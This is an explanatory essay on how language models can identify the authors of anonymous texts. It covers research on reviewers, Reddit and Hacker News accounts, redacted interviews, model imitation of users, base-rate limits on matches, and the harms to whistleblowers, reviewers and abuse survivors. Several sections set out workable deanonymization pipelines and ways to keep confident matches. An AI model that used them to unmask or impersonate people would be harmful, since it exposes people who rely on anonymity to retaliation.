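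AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Desai and colleagues estimated this by giving the model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of the stories by people it rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by people it rated as unknown.

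These ratings predicted success better than any outside measure of prominence. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's own ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount a user had posted. One model's ratings also predicted which authors another model would name, which suggests that the ratings mostly reflect what is on the internet rather than the peculiarities of one model.

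Fable 5.2's success at identifying ICML reviewers correlated more with how often their names appeared in web text than with their academic eminence. The researchers searched a large public collection of web text, similar to what companies train on, for each reviewer's name close to the name of a major machine-learning conference. The number of mentions had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers published and 0.11 for citations. None of these correlations is strong, and counting mentions of a name is a crude way to estimate how much of someone's prose is in the training data.

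People with low familiarity ratings can still be identified. On Reddit, Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 66% of comments from accounts with an average rating of at least 1.5, but only 6% of comments from the rest. The lower-rated accounts nevertheless supplied 70 of its 126 correct answers because there were so many of them.

More reasoning also helps identify some of these people. The next table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy on 442 Reddit comments at its lowest and highest effort settings.

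| Familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The large gain in the second row comes from only 19 accounts, so its size is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on accounts they rated as a little familiar. Desai and colleagues compare this with research on factual questions, where reasoning helps models more with obscure facts than with popular ones. A model may therefore be able to identify a person if it reasons a little longer, even when a quick query fails.

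Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. It also named the writer of 68% of the six researchers' ordinary reviews but 31% of their meta-reviews, the shorter texts in which a senior reviewer sums up the other reviews. The meta-reviews all came from two people.

### Is it style at all?

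Research on authorship has usually tried to separate how people write from what they write about. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) explains that a system must ignore the subject to recognise the same author in a different genre. Desai and colleagues' prompt does not tell the model to ignore the subject. A reviewer who complains that a paper overlooks an obscure method reveals an interest in that method, which may narrow the list of possible reviewers far more than the wording of the complaint does.

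The researchers tested how much a paper's topic alone reveals about who wrote it, using 34 new papers on language processing that Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | At least one name was a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
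| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Knowing the broad topic is clearly not enough to identify an author. The increase from 53% with abstracts to 76% with full texts, about eight papers, does not measure style, because the full text also contains the methods, examples and citations. The prompts also differed. Those for the keywords and abstracts included a statement that the question was not who had written the paper, so a model that recognised the authors' wording had no reason to use it. However, an abstract already contains a great deal about the specific idea behind a paper, and that was enough to find an author of more than half of the papers.

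A similar test on reviews is more informative. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28.4% of the time when given the review itself, but only 2.0% of the time when given just the title and abstract of the paper under review. The paper corresponds to the position in the earlier discussion of chess, and the review to the move. The paper reveals little about who reviewed it, so nearly all the identifying information is in the review. However, the review reflects the reviewer's opinions and expertise as well as their habits of wording.

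The most obvious clue in a response is a reference to the writer's own work. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's publications. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of these and 17% of the rest, but the reviews with self-citations accounted for only about a quarter of its correct identifications. For papers, accuracy was 72% with self-citations and 42% without. Researchers who cite themselves may also be better known, in which case part of the difference comes from the model's familiarity with them.

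The models' explanations mention both style and content. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed "Lost Child", a story published in *The New Yorker* in September 2026, to Joyce Carol Oates. It cited sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that open with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks, and judged this combination of style and theme typical of her. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing. By its account, the view about growth narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the language ruled out most of those.

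In a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the review's format or layout. Content seems to be the more useful clue, but the model may also mention format because it has not recognised the writer and has little else to cite. Explanations are also weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in other models' explanations of these reviews and found support for 95.9% of them, but a claim can be true without having affected the answer.

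Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, argue more firmly that models identify writers by content. They gave older, openly available models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, one of whom had written it. The best model picked the right person 42% of the time when the other four worked on similar problems, and 69% of the time when they were random researchers from any field. Gloire and Mitra conclude that the models recognise how researchers frame problems, and that removing stylistic clues would not keep researchers anonymous.

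The drop from 69% to 42% shows that the models rely heavily on a person's field. Style may still play a part, because the abstracts were still in the authors' own words. Some of the papers may also have been in the training data, since they date from January 2024 onwards and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, came out in September 2024.

Gloire and Mitra also report that the model did almost four times as well as human researchers, who were right only 11% of the time. But random guessing among five candidates would be right 20% of the time, so it is fairer to say that the model did twice as well as chance. Twenty people judged five papers each, and 11 correct answers out of 100 is low enough to suggest that something misled them, such as a preference for famous names, or that the scoring penalised people who gave several candidates equal marks.

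Their model did about equally well on a paper's most and least published authors, whereas familiarity made an enormous difference in the study by Desai and colleagues. The list of names may explain this, because a model choosing from five names can reject the four whose work doesn't fit, while a model without a list cannot produce a name it has never learned. If so, obscure people are much less safe from an attacker who already has a few suspects, such as a manager who wants to know which employee wrote a complaint.

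Repeating the 2012 experiment with pairs of blogs would separate style from content most cleanly, because it would test whether a model can use someone's writing on one subject to identify them from their writing on another. The ICML reviews partly test this. The reviewers' public writing consisted mainly of papers, which read quite differently from reviews, so the models must have used something common to both genres, but the subject was still machine learning. The Reddit comments allow a rough check on a change of subject, because 47 of them came from people who had not posted in the community where the comment appeared during the twelve months the researchers counted. Opus 5.5 identified none of these people and Fable 5.2 identified one. Some of them may have written very little anywhere on Reddit, so the result doesn't show that the change of subject protected them.

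Rewording the texts is another partial test of whether the models rely on wording or content. When the researchers had Argon rewrite the texts to disguise their style, accuracy fell, but many writers remained identifiable. The models therefore use the original wording to some extent, but can often identify a writer without it. Someone who changes only the wording to stay anonymous can still be identified from the content.

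### Writing like the people they recognise

The chess models that identify players use what they learned by imitating them. Desai and colleagues looked for the same connection in language models. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, each with the name of a community, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each account without giving it any samples. They then gave each imitation to Opus 5.5 in a new query and asked who had written it.

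| Accounts | Number | Recognised from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified from real comments | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 (0%) |

The model could imitate mostly the people it could also recognise. Knowing a username was not enough, as the second row shows. The model may have learned who the people behind those usernames are, or what they usually discuss, without learning how they write.

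This is expected, given how language models learn. They are trained largely to predict the next piece of text, and web pages often show an author's name next to what the author wrote. A model that predicts a comment better when it has the username has learned something about how that person differs from others. As with chess moves, that knowledge also helps the model infer the name from the comment. The username plays the same role as a style vector in the chess system of Omi and colleagues, but the information about the person is somewhere in the general model's parameters, not in a separate file that the company could delete.

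The experiment probably overstates how good the imitations are, because the same model wrote and judged them. The model could recognise a favourite topic or pet phrase that it had exaggerated, even if the real person seldom wrote that way. It may also tend to name certain prominent members of a community whatever the comment says, which would raise its score on both the real comments and the imitations of those members. Using a different model or regular readers of the same forum as judges would better test whether the imitations could deceive anyone.

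Even so, the attempt required only a username. Desai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models such as GPT-4o had trouble imitating ordinary people even when given several samples of those people's writing.

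## How far can a match be trusted?

Suppose one of 100,000 people wrote an anonymous post, and a program compares the post with known writing by each of them. The program matches the true author 95% of the time and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. A search through all 100,000 people would then produce about 1,000 false matches and at most one true one, so any particular match is almost certainly wrong.

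To reach 90% precision, the program could make only one false match for every nine true ones. It finds 0.95 true matches per search on average, so it could make at most about 0.11 false ones among the 99,999 strangers. Its false-match rate would have to be about one in a million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1%.

The same program is far more useful when there are few suspects. By Bayes' theorem, a match multiplies the odds that someone is the author by 95, the ratio between the two match rates. If 100,000 people are equally likely to be the author, a match raises the chance for one of them to only about 1 in 1,000. If there are ten, it raises the chance from 10% to 91%. This calculation requires the program's evidence to be separate from the evidence that produced the list of suspects. If a manager suspects ten people because they know the subject of the post, and the program also matches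 people by subject, the calculation counts the same clue twice.

### Finding the right person and knowing when to stop

High accuracy in a closed-world test, where everyone to be identified is in the candidate pool, doesn't show that a match can be trusted when the person might not be in the pool. The 2021 chess program identified 86% of players from a pool of 2,844 in such a test. If it were given 1,000 anonymous accounts, 100 of them belonging to people in the pool, and named the nearest candidate for each, it would be right about 86 times, so its precision would be below 9%. Rejecting matches below a minimum score would help only if players outside the pool got lower scores than those in it, which a closed-world test doesn't measure.

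Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that a method can be good at picking the right person from a pool of candidates but nearly useless for telling whether that person is in the pool at all. They used embeddings to match Reddit users with later comments by the same people. The most similar of 10,000 candidates was the right one about 60% of the time. They then added users who had no match in the pool and ranked all the users by how similar their best candidate was. The ranking was barely better than random at putting users with a real match first.

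### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Their full system deals with this in four steps: extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal. The system then converts each summary into an embedding and finds the most similar candidates. Next, a language model compares these candidates with the unknown person and picks the best match. Finally, the system scores how plausible each proposed match is, so that the attacker can keep the best and discard the rest.

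Several matching details can make a match credible even if it was very unlikely at first. Suppose an account mentions a town where one candidate in 1,000 lives, a job that one in 500 has and a hobby that one in 200 shares. If these facts are independent, only one stranger in 100 million would match all three. But such facts are often related, because some towns have many people in the same profession, so the true proportion of strangers who match is higher.

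The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. For one dataset, they took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The system then started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's Hacker News account. For the other two datasets, they split individual Reddit users' activity into two parts and tried to match the parts. One dataset separated activity in a large film community from activity in five smaller ones. The other separated earlier comments from later ones, with a year's comments removed in between.

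| Task | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Earlier to later Reddit comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The film task was hard because the system could use only film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and 48% of users had mentioned just one film in both places. For users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places, recall at 90% precision was 48.1%.

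On LinkedIn, reasoning helped most when high precision was required. A cheaper model chose one of the 100 most similar accounts, or none, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then checked the pair. This raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. An adaptation of a well-known method for identifying people from their Netflix ratings reached 0.1%.

To calibrate the matches between earlier and later Reddit comments, the researchers ran a tournament in which a smaller model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and picked the more plausible one. Each round paired matches with similar ratings, and the ratings after 15 rounds determined the final ranking. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%, but the method requires a large batch of people to identify, so it is no use to someone investigating a single account.

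Recall fell fairly slowly as the pool of candidates grew. On LinkedIn, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated to 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though the last figure assumes that the trend continues far beyond any pool size they tested.

Results at very high precision are fragile. With all 89,000 candidates, the study reports recall at 99% precision as 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another. At this precision, only four or five of about 450 matches can be wrong, so one or two extra errors can change the result considerably.

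### What if most people have no match?

In all these results, every person to be matched had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also give a formula for precision when some do not:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. TPR is recall, the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches with someone else. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom the system still names someone. Suppose recall is 50% and both error rates are 2%. Precision is then 96% if everyone has a match, 93% if half do, and only 20% if one in a hundred does.

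The researchers estimate that their method could still identify at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require an FPIR of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision at that recall to about 4%. They found none, but zero false matches in 5,000 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

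Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who value their anonymity. They expect lower recall in real attacks but see no reason for a higher rate of wrong guesses. Even if they are right, precision would fall. In a separate experiment, they gave 338 anonymised Hacker News profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so its precision was 90%. If it had named only 34 correctly and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 58%.

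### Facts rather than style

The system mostly recognises what people say about themselves. Lermen and colleagues describe semantic content as their main signal. For the comparison of earlier and later comments, they instruct the model to leave common traits of tone, such as sarcasm and swearing, out of its summaries and to include lasting, distinctive facts, such as the person's city, profession, pets, hobbies and political views.

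This is therefore not behavioural stylometry in the strict sense, and its success does not show that style can identify people at the same scale. Facts have an advantage for investigators because other people can check them. Someone can find out whether a suspect worked at a certain hospital in 2023, but a style similarity score gives them nothing comparable to look up.

### Interviews with the names removed

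In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss published work and had an AI agent search the web for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

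The agent rated its confidence as "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared the methods, results, dates and team members in each interview with the publications the agent had found, and accepted six of the matches. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, and the agent had found earlier papers by what looked like the same group. Finding the right paper doesn't always identify the speaker, since a paper may have many authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one.

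Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews, and it named 11 people. They rejected two of the names because they contradicted something in the transcript, and judged the other nine correct. Nobody could check the names against a list of the real participants. The researchers accepted a match because the transcript agreed with the person's public record, which was also why the agent had proposed it. That agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm a match, although a contradiction can expose a wrong one.

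The match rate also depends on which interviews are searched. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed several rounds of checking, or 3.4%. The rate was 25% among the 24 interviews that Li had selected because they mentioned publications.

### How much is the model's confidence worth?

To measure errors against known identities, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They asked models to identify the speakers and label each suggested name with a confidence level. For the six strongest setups with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those labelled "high" or "very high".

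A rule about which confidence labels to trust may work for one model and fail for another. Answers that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "very high" confidence had 97% precision, but those it labelled "high" had only 44%. Removing web search reduced the share of suggestions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 labelled high-confidence from 21.1% to 6.5%, and precision among those stayed above 93%. The same change raised the share for DeepSeek's V4 Flash from 14.9% to 60.5%, and the precision of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%.

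These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary people. Every artificial interview was based on someone who had taken part in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. Many participants in a real survey have no such page, so the models would have more chances to name the wrong person.

Desai and colleagues gave their models only a single text and no web search, and also asked for a confidence level with each answer. On texts published after the models' training, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, although its average stated confidence was only 17%. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who ignored the rest would therefore keep about four-fifths of the correct answers and avoid most of the mistakes.

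Fable 5.2 was wrong while stating a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers. The share was 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. These are shares of all answers, including the many low-confidence ones, so they don't measure how often a confident answer is wrong. At Fable 5.2's rate, a search through a million comments would produce 3,000 confident false attributions.

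Getting the same name from repeated runs of a model doesn't guarantee that the match is correct. In a test on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for 32.6% of comments. That name was correct for 25.0% of all comments, so about 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Repeated runs rely on the same training data, so they can repeat the same mistake, such as naming a prominent forum member whose interests fit the comment.

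A system can also return several names. In their test of double-blind review, Gloire and Mitra asked models to rank a list of candidates and assign a confidence to each. An investigator can then form a set of suspects by taking candidates from the top of the list until their confidences add up to a chosen level, such as 90%. If the confidences are accurate, a 90% set contains the true author 90% of the time. The size of the set shows how uncertain the attribution is, since a set of four out of five candidates rules out only one of them.

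### What breaks a match?

People change, so old reference material can become misleading. If a change of job and hobbies lowers the true author's score, a program that must give an answer will name somebody else, while one with a threshold may correctly name nobody. The Reddit experiment shows that many people remain recognisable after a gap of a year, partly because the summaries left out temporary circumstances such as looking for work. It did not measure how recall falls over gaps of five or ten years. Time can also make people easier to identify. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as the work they described is published.

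Shared accounts cause a different problem. A program that averages the games on a chess account treats them all as one person's. If two siblings share the account, the average lies somewhere between their styles and may be closest to a third player's. The program can then name someone who never used the account. Adding more games from both siblings makes the average more stable but doesn't correct the error. Comparing individual games before averaging could reveal that they form two groups.

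AI editing removes some of the author's wording and adds the model's. When Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite the reviews researchers had contributed, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. An investigator may not know that an AI has edited a text. Fable 5.2 recognised AI-written prose in 96.5% of documents written entirely by an AI, but in only 81.2% of those where an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of those edits were very light, which made them harder to detect but also left more of the person's own wording.

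Deliberate imitation is the most serious problem because it can produce a confident match with an innocent person. When Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations of Reddit users, it did best on the users it could already recognise, so the people a model identifies most reliably may also be the easiest to frame.

Framing someone could be easier still if the system relies on facts. A forger could mention the target's town, employer and unusual hobby without learning how she writes. Wen and Li tested a related case by replacing identifying details in their interviews with plausible false ones. This halved the models' average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. If a forger had planted the clues, the same tendency could lead a model to discount evidence that would clear the target.

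### Vitalik Buterin's challenge

In July 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, publicly challenged people to find a document about Ethereum that he said he had published without his name on it at some point in the decade. He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important.

Someone found it with the help of AI. Buterin confirmed the answer and explained that he had written the text, a 2024 post, in Chinese. He had translated it into English with Qwen2.5, a language model running on his own computer, and corrected the mistakes by hand. The translation had disguised his prose, but according to Buterin, the AI had detected his intellectual habits and the way he explained mathematics and algorithms.

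The case is good evidence that changing the wording may not hide an author, but the base rate was unusually favourable. Everyone knew that the document existed, who had written it and roughly how important it was. If there were 2,000 plausible documents, the odds against any one were only about 2,000 to 1. If one contained explanations that were 20,000 times more likely to appear if Buterin had written it than if he hadn't, it would have been a fairly safe answer. Without the announcement, a searcher would not have known whether there was anything to find. Buterin could also confirm the right answer, and we can't tell from a single winner how many other people confidently chose the wrong document.

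### In a newsroom

A match can give a journalist a reason to investigate. In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked experts to compare the novel's language with that of books by Rowling and other writers. The comparison supported the tip, and Rowling then admitted she was the author. The experts already had a suspect from the tip, and Rowling could confirm the answer.

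The literary magazine *Granta* relied on a model more directly in May 2026. After people claimed that AI had written a story it had published, which later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, *Granta* asked Claude whether this was true. Many people mocked the magazine, and the author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked a model only a few months too early, because the best models now detect AI text about as well as specialised programs do. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written.

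Carbon's error rate may be higher on new writing. It flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that the detector Pangram had labelled human, although some of the flagged articles may have contained AI text. If all of them were false alarms, about five false accusations could be expected among 1,000 honest entrants to a prize. An editor would need drafts, notes or an explanation from the writer before publishing an accusation, and the same applies when a model is used to identify the author of an anonymous text.

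### In a workplace

An employer looking for the author of an anonymous complaint often has a short list of suspects, which makes a match much more likely to be correct. But the 91% calculated earlier applies only if the author is certainly one of the ten suspects. If there is a 50% chance that someone outside the list wrote the complaint, the probability that a matched employee is the author falls to 83%.

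Colleagues also resemble one another more than strangers do, because they share jargon, templates and knowledge of the same events. In Gloire and Mitra's test, the best model was much less accurate when all the candidates worked on similar problems. Suppose a program wrongly matched 10% of colleagues instead of 1%. Even if the author was certainly among the ten, the probability that a matched employee was the author would be 51%. That barely meets the usual standard in civil cases, that a claim is more likely true than not, and it would be a poor basis for dismissing someone.

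### In court

Courts require different amounts of evidence for different decisions. In 1995 the *Washington Post* published a manifesto by the Unabomber, who had been sending bombs in the United States since 1978. David Kaczynski recognised ideas and phrases that his brother Ted had used. Investigators compared the manifesto with Ted's letters and other writings, and used the similarities to help justify their application for a warrant to search his cabin. There they found a bomb and the original manuscript, physical evidence that did not depend on style.

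A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a match alone is unlikely to provide. A jury may mistake the false-match rate for the chance that the defendant is innocent. If the rate is one in 1,000 and the police found the defendant by searching 100,000 people, about 100 others would match as well, so the match alone does not make him 99.9% likely to be guilty.

US federal courts also consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate. A model that names people from memory has no single error rate, because the rate depends on the kind of text, the version of the model, how much information it has about the suspects and how many other people could have written the text. An expert would need to test the same version on similar texts by comparable people, including cases where the true author was not among the suspects.

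## Who would use this, and who would be harmed?

Most public evidence on identifying people by their behaviour comes from researchers, who test their methods on data where they can check the answers. People who use these methods in practice have less reason to publish. A game company that explained how it catches returning cheats would help them avoid being caught, and an employer who had unmasked a whistleblower would be unlikely to reveal how. In the table, "possible" means that no case seems to have become public, so some of these uses may already be happening.

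| Use | Who could do it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting computer help in games | Game sites | Documented |
| Finding a banned player's new account | Game sites | Demonstrated in research |
| Checking who is at the keyboard | Banks, employers, websites | Documented |
| Coaching people on their own mistakes | Game sites, software makers | Partly demonstrated in research |
| Investigating who wrote an unsigned text | Police, journalists | Documented |
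| Unmasking anonymous reviewers | Anyone who receives a review | Demonstrated in research |
| Linking a person's separate accounts | Anyone, if the accounts are public | Demonstrated in research |
| Unmasking whistleblowers, activists or abuse survivors | Employers, governments, former partners | Possible |
| Tracking people across websites by their style | Governments, large platforms | Possible |
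| Practising against a model of a specific person | Opponents, negotiators | Possible; suitable chess models exist |
| Recording employees in order to imitate them | Employers | Documented |

### Games, logins and coaching

Game companies already hold a record of everything their players do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues credit the Lichess community with an impressive ability to catch people who secretly use a chess program. Moves that agree too often with a strong program's are suspicious whoever makes them, so this kind of cheating can be caught without knowing who the player is. Identification is needed to recognise a banned cheat who returns under a new name. The 2021 chess program could in principle help with this, but a cheat's old games are a poor reference set if a computer chose many of the moves.

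Some banks monitor how customers type and move the mouse to notice if a stranger takes over after login. This is called continuous authentication, and it is difficult because it involves so many checks. Suppose a system with TypeNet's equal error rate of 4.8% checked an office worker after every 50 keystrokes. A worker who made 10,000 keystrokes in a day would be checked 200 times and set off about ten false alarms. A practical system would have to combine several samples before locking anyone out, or respond to an alarm by asking for a password.

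McIlroy-Young and colleagues built their 400 personalised chess models with coaching in mind. A coaching program could run Anna's model and a population model for her level on the same positions, and pick out those where only Anna's model predicts a blunder. These positions would point to weaknesses that are not typical of her level. The study showed that the models can predict a player's mistakes, but did not show that players improve by training with them. Commercial products such as Play Magnus and the personality bots on Chess.com are already advertised as playing like particular people. Their makers have not disclosed how the products work, and in 2022 the researchers reported a common belief that these products were just weakened versions of ordinary chess programs.

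### People who want to stay anonymous

In April 2026 the *New York Times* named the British computer scientist Adam Back as the likely inventor of Bitcoin, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the reporter John Carreyrou spent more than a year on the investigation and used 134,308 posts from three mailing lists. Three separate analyses of writing style found Back the closest match. Back's writing contained 67 of the 325 unusual hyphenation errors found in Satoshi's, nearly twice as many as the next suspect's.

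Back denies being Satoshi. The analyses show that he resembles Satoshi more than the other people compared, but someone would have come first even if the real Satoshi had never posted on those lists. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), who knew some of the people involved, took no position. In *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, he called the article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing". Fortune (2026) reports that *Newsweek* named a different man in 2014 and that an HBO documentary wrongly named a Canadian software developer in 2024. Anyone named as Satoshi may attract thieves and extortionists, even if the match is wrong, because many people believe that Satoshi owns a fortune in bitcoin.

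Desai and colleagues are more concerned about people with less power. They warn that reviewers could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected, and that harassers could expose the people behind forum accounts. They consider identification especially dangerous for whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. They do not report any real cases, but their experiments closely resemble the reviewer's situation, since a rejected author has a motive and the text of the review, and only needs to paste it into a chatbot.

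Senior reviewers are easier to identify, but junior ones may be harmed more if they are identified. Six researchers contributed their own reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior in 66% of their full reviews and the other four in 23%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 71% and 14%.

A whistleblower's employer has the emails of everyone on the staff, and an abuser may have years of messages from a former partner. Both can therefore use methods that compare texts, which work even if the language model's training data included nothing by or about the author. An abuser could already recognise a familiar story in a support forum by reading it, but software would let him search thousands more accounts than he has time to read. Governments can often order a website to reveal who owns an account, so style would be most useful to them when the site is abroad or the owner has hidden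 her internet connection.

People also keep parts of their lives separate for ordinary reasons. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, gives the example of office workers who publish erotica and don't want their colleagues to know. Lermen and colleagues showed that software can link separate identities by matching LinkedIn profiles with accounts on a technology forum, though mainly through facts the users mentioned rather than their style.

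In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from her writing. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes how the model named her from unpublished texts, including some from her schooldays and some in genres she had never published in. SFist (2026) reports that 125 words of an unpublished political column were enough, even though she had logged out and was using a private browser window.

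Piper's experiment also matters because people tell chatbots things they would never publish. A user who logs out hides her account name from the company, but a model that recognises her style could still give the company her real name. There is no public evidence that any AI company identifies users this way.

### Practising against a copy

Imitation can harm people who have never tried to be anonymous. *Mimetic Models*, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, describes these harms. It distinguishes models that help someone prepare for an encounter with the person being imitated from models that take that person's place.

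Suppose Ben is preparing to play Anna in a chess tournament. He has a personalised model trained on her public games and a population model of players at her level. In one opening he can choose between a safe move and a trap. The safe move gives him an expected score of 0.50, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If he sets the trap, he can expect 0.90 if his opponent makes a natural-looking mistake but only 0.40 if she finds the right reply. With a probability p of the mistake, his expected score from the trap is

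0.90p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.50p.

The trap is better than the safe move only if p is above 20%.

| Opponent | Chance of the mistake | Expected score from the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Typical player at Anna's level, by the population model | 15% | 0.475 |
| Anna, by her personalised model | 40% | 0.600 |

Ben should play safe against a typical opponent and set the trap for Anna. He doesn't have to find her weakness himself. *Mimetic Models* points out that a superhuman chess program could play against the model and look for weaknesses he would never have thought to test.

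Such a search will also find many traps that the model falls into but Anna would avoid, because it covers thousands of positions and the personalised chess models fail to predict about four moves in ten. Ben would have to check the most promising traps against her real games. Chess players have long studied their opponents' games, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave open whether practising against a model works better. If it does, players who can get such models will have an unfair advantage over those who can't.

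Suppose Ben wants to buy Anna's company and has a model trained on her emails. He can try a hundred opening offers on it, with different deadlines and tones of voice, and see which ones produce replies that accept a lower price. In a real negotiation, an insulting offer may end the talks, and Anna learns something about Ben from his questions. Testing the offers on the model avoids both risks.

*Mimetic Models* makes the same point about job interviews. By practising on a model of the interviewer, an applicant might learn which parts of his experience to emphasise, which could help them both. He might also learn that she likes baseball, has two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and use this to win her sympathy. The researchers see dating as the clearest case of missing consent. Someone who has rehearsed a first date many times with a model of the other person has an advantage that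 depends on the other person not knowing about the rehearsals.

Chess models are accurate enough to make Ben's first plan realistic. There is much less evidence that models can imitate people accurately in negotiations. Claude Opus 5.5 could imitate some Reddit users well enough that it recognised them in its own imitations, but writing a comment in someone's style is much easier than predicting the lowest price that person would accept.

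### Replacing the person

A model that takes the target's place threatens people who are valued for being hard to replace. *Mimetic Models* describes a hypothetical tutoring company that uses a model of a popular tutor when he is ill. Customers are just as satisfied, and the company wonders whether it still needs him. Unlike ordinary automation, which replaces people who do a job in a standard way, the model would replace him because of what is distinctive about him. Champions such as Magnus Carlsen have been able to charge up to tens of thousands of dollars for a game, and a convincing model could lower that price.

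A model can also damage its target's reputation. If it is rude to a student or loses an imaginary match against a rival, people may think less of the real person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that this risk can grow as models improve, because people dismiss the mistakes of a crude imitation but attribute those of an accurate one to the target. Fraudsters could also use accurate models to keep up a long conversation while posing as someone the victim trusts.

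The same technology can benefit the target if he controls it. A chess coach could charge students less to practise against a model of himself than to play him in person. He would be the target, creator and operator, so consent would not be a problem. He should still tell his students whether they are playing him or the model.

### Recorded at work

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record how its US employees use their computers. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) describes software that captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes periodic screenshots. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson says AI agents need real examples of how people do things like navigating dropdown menus.

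Meta apparently wanted to model how people in general use computers, not to copy any one employee. Employees could still lose their jobs as a result. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

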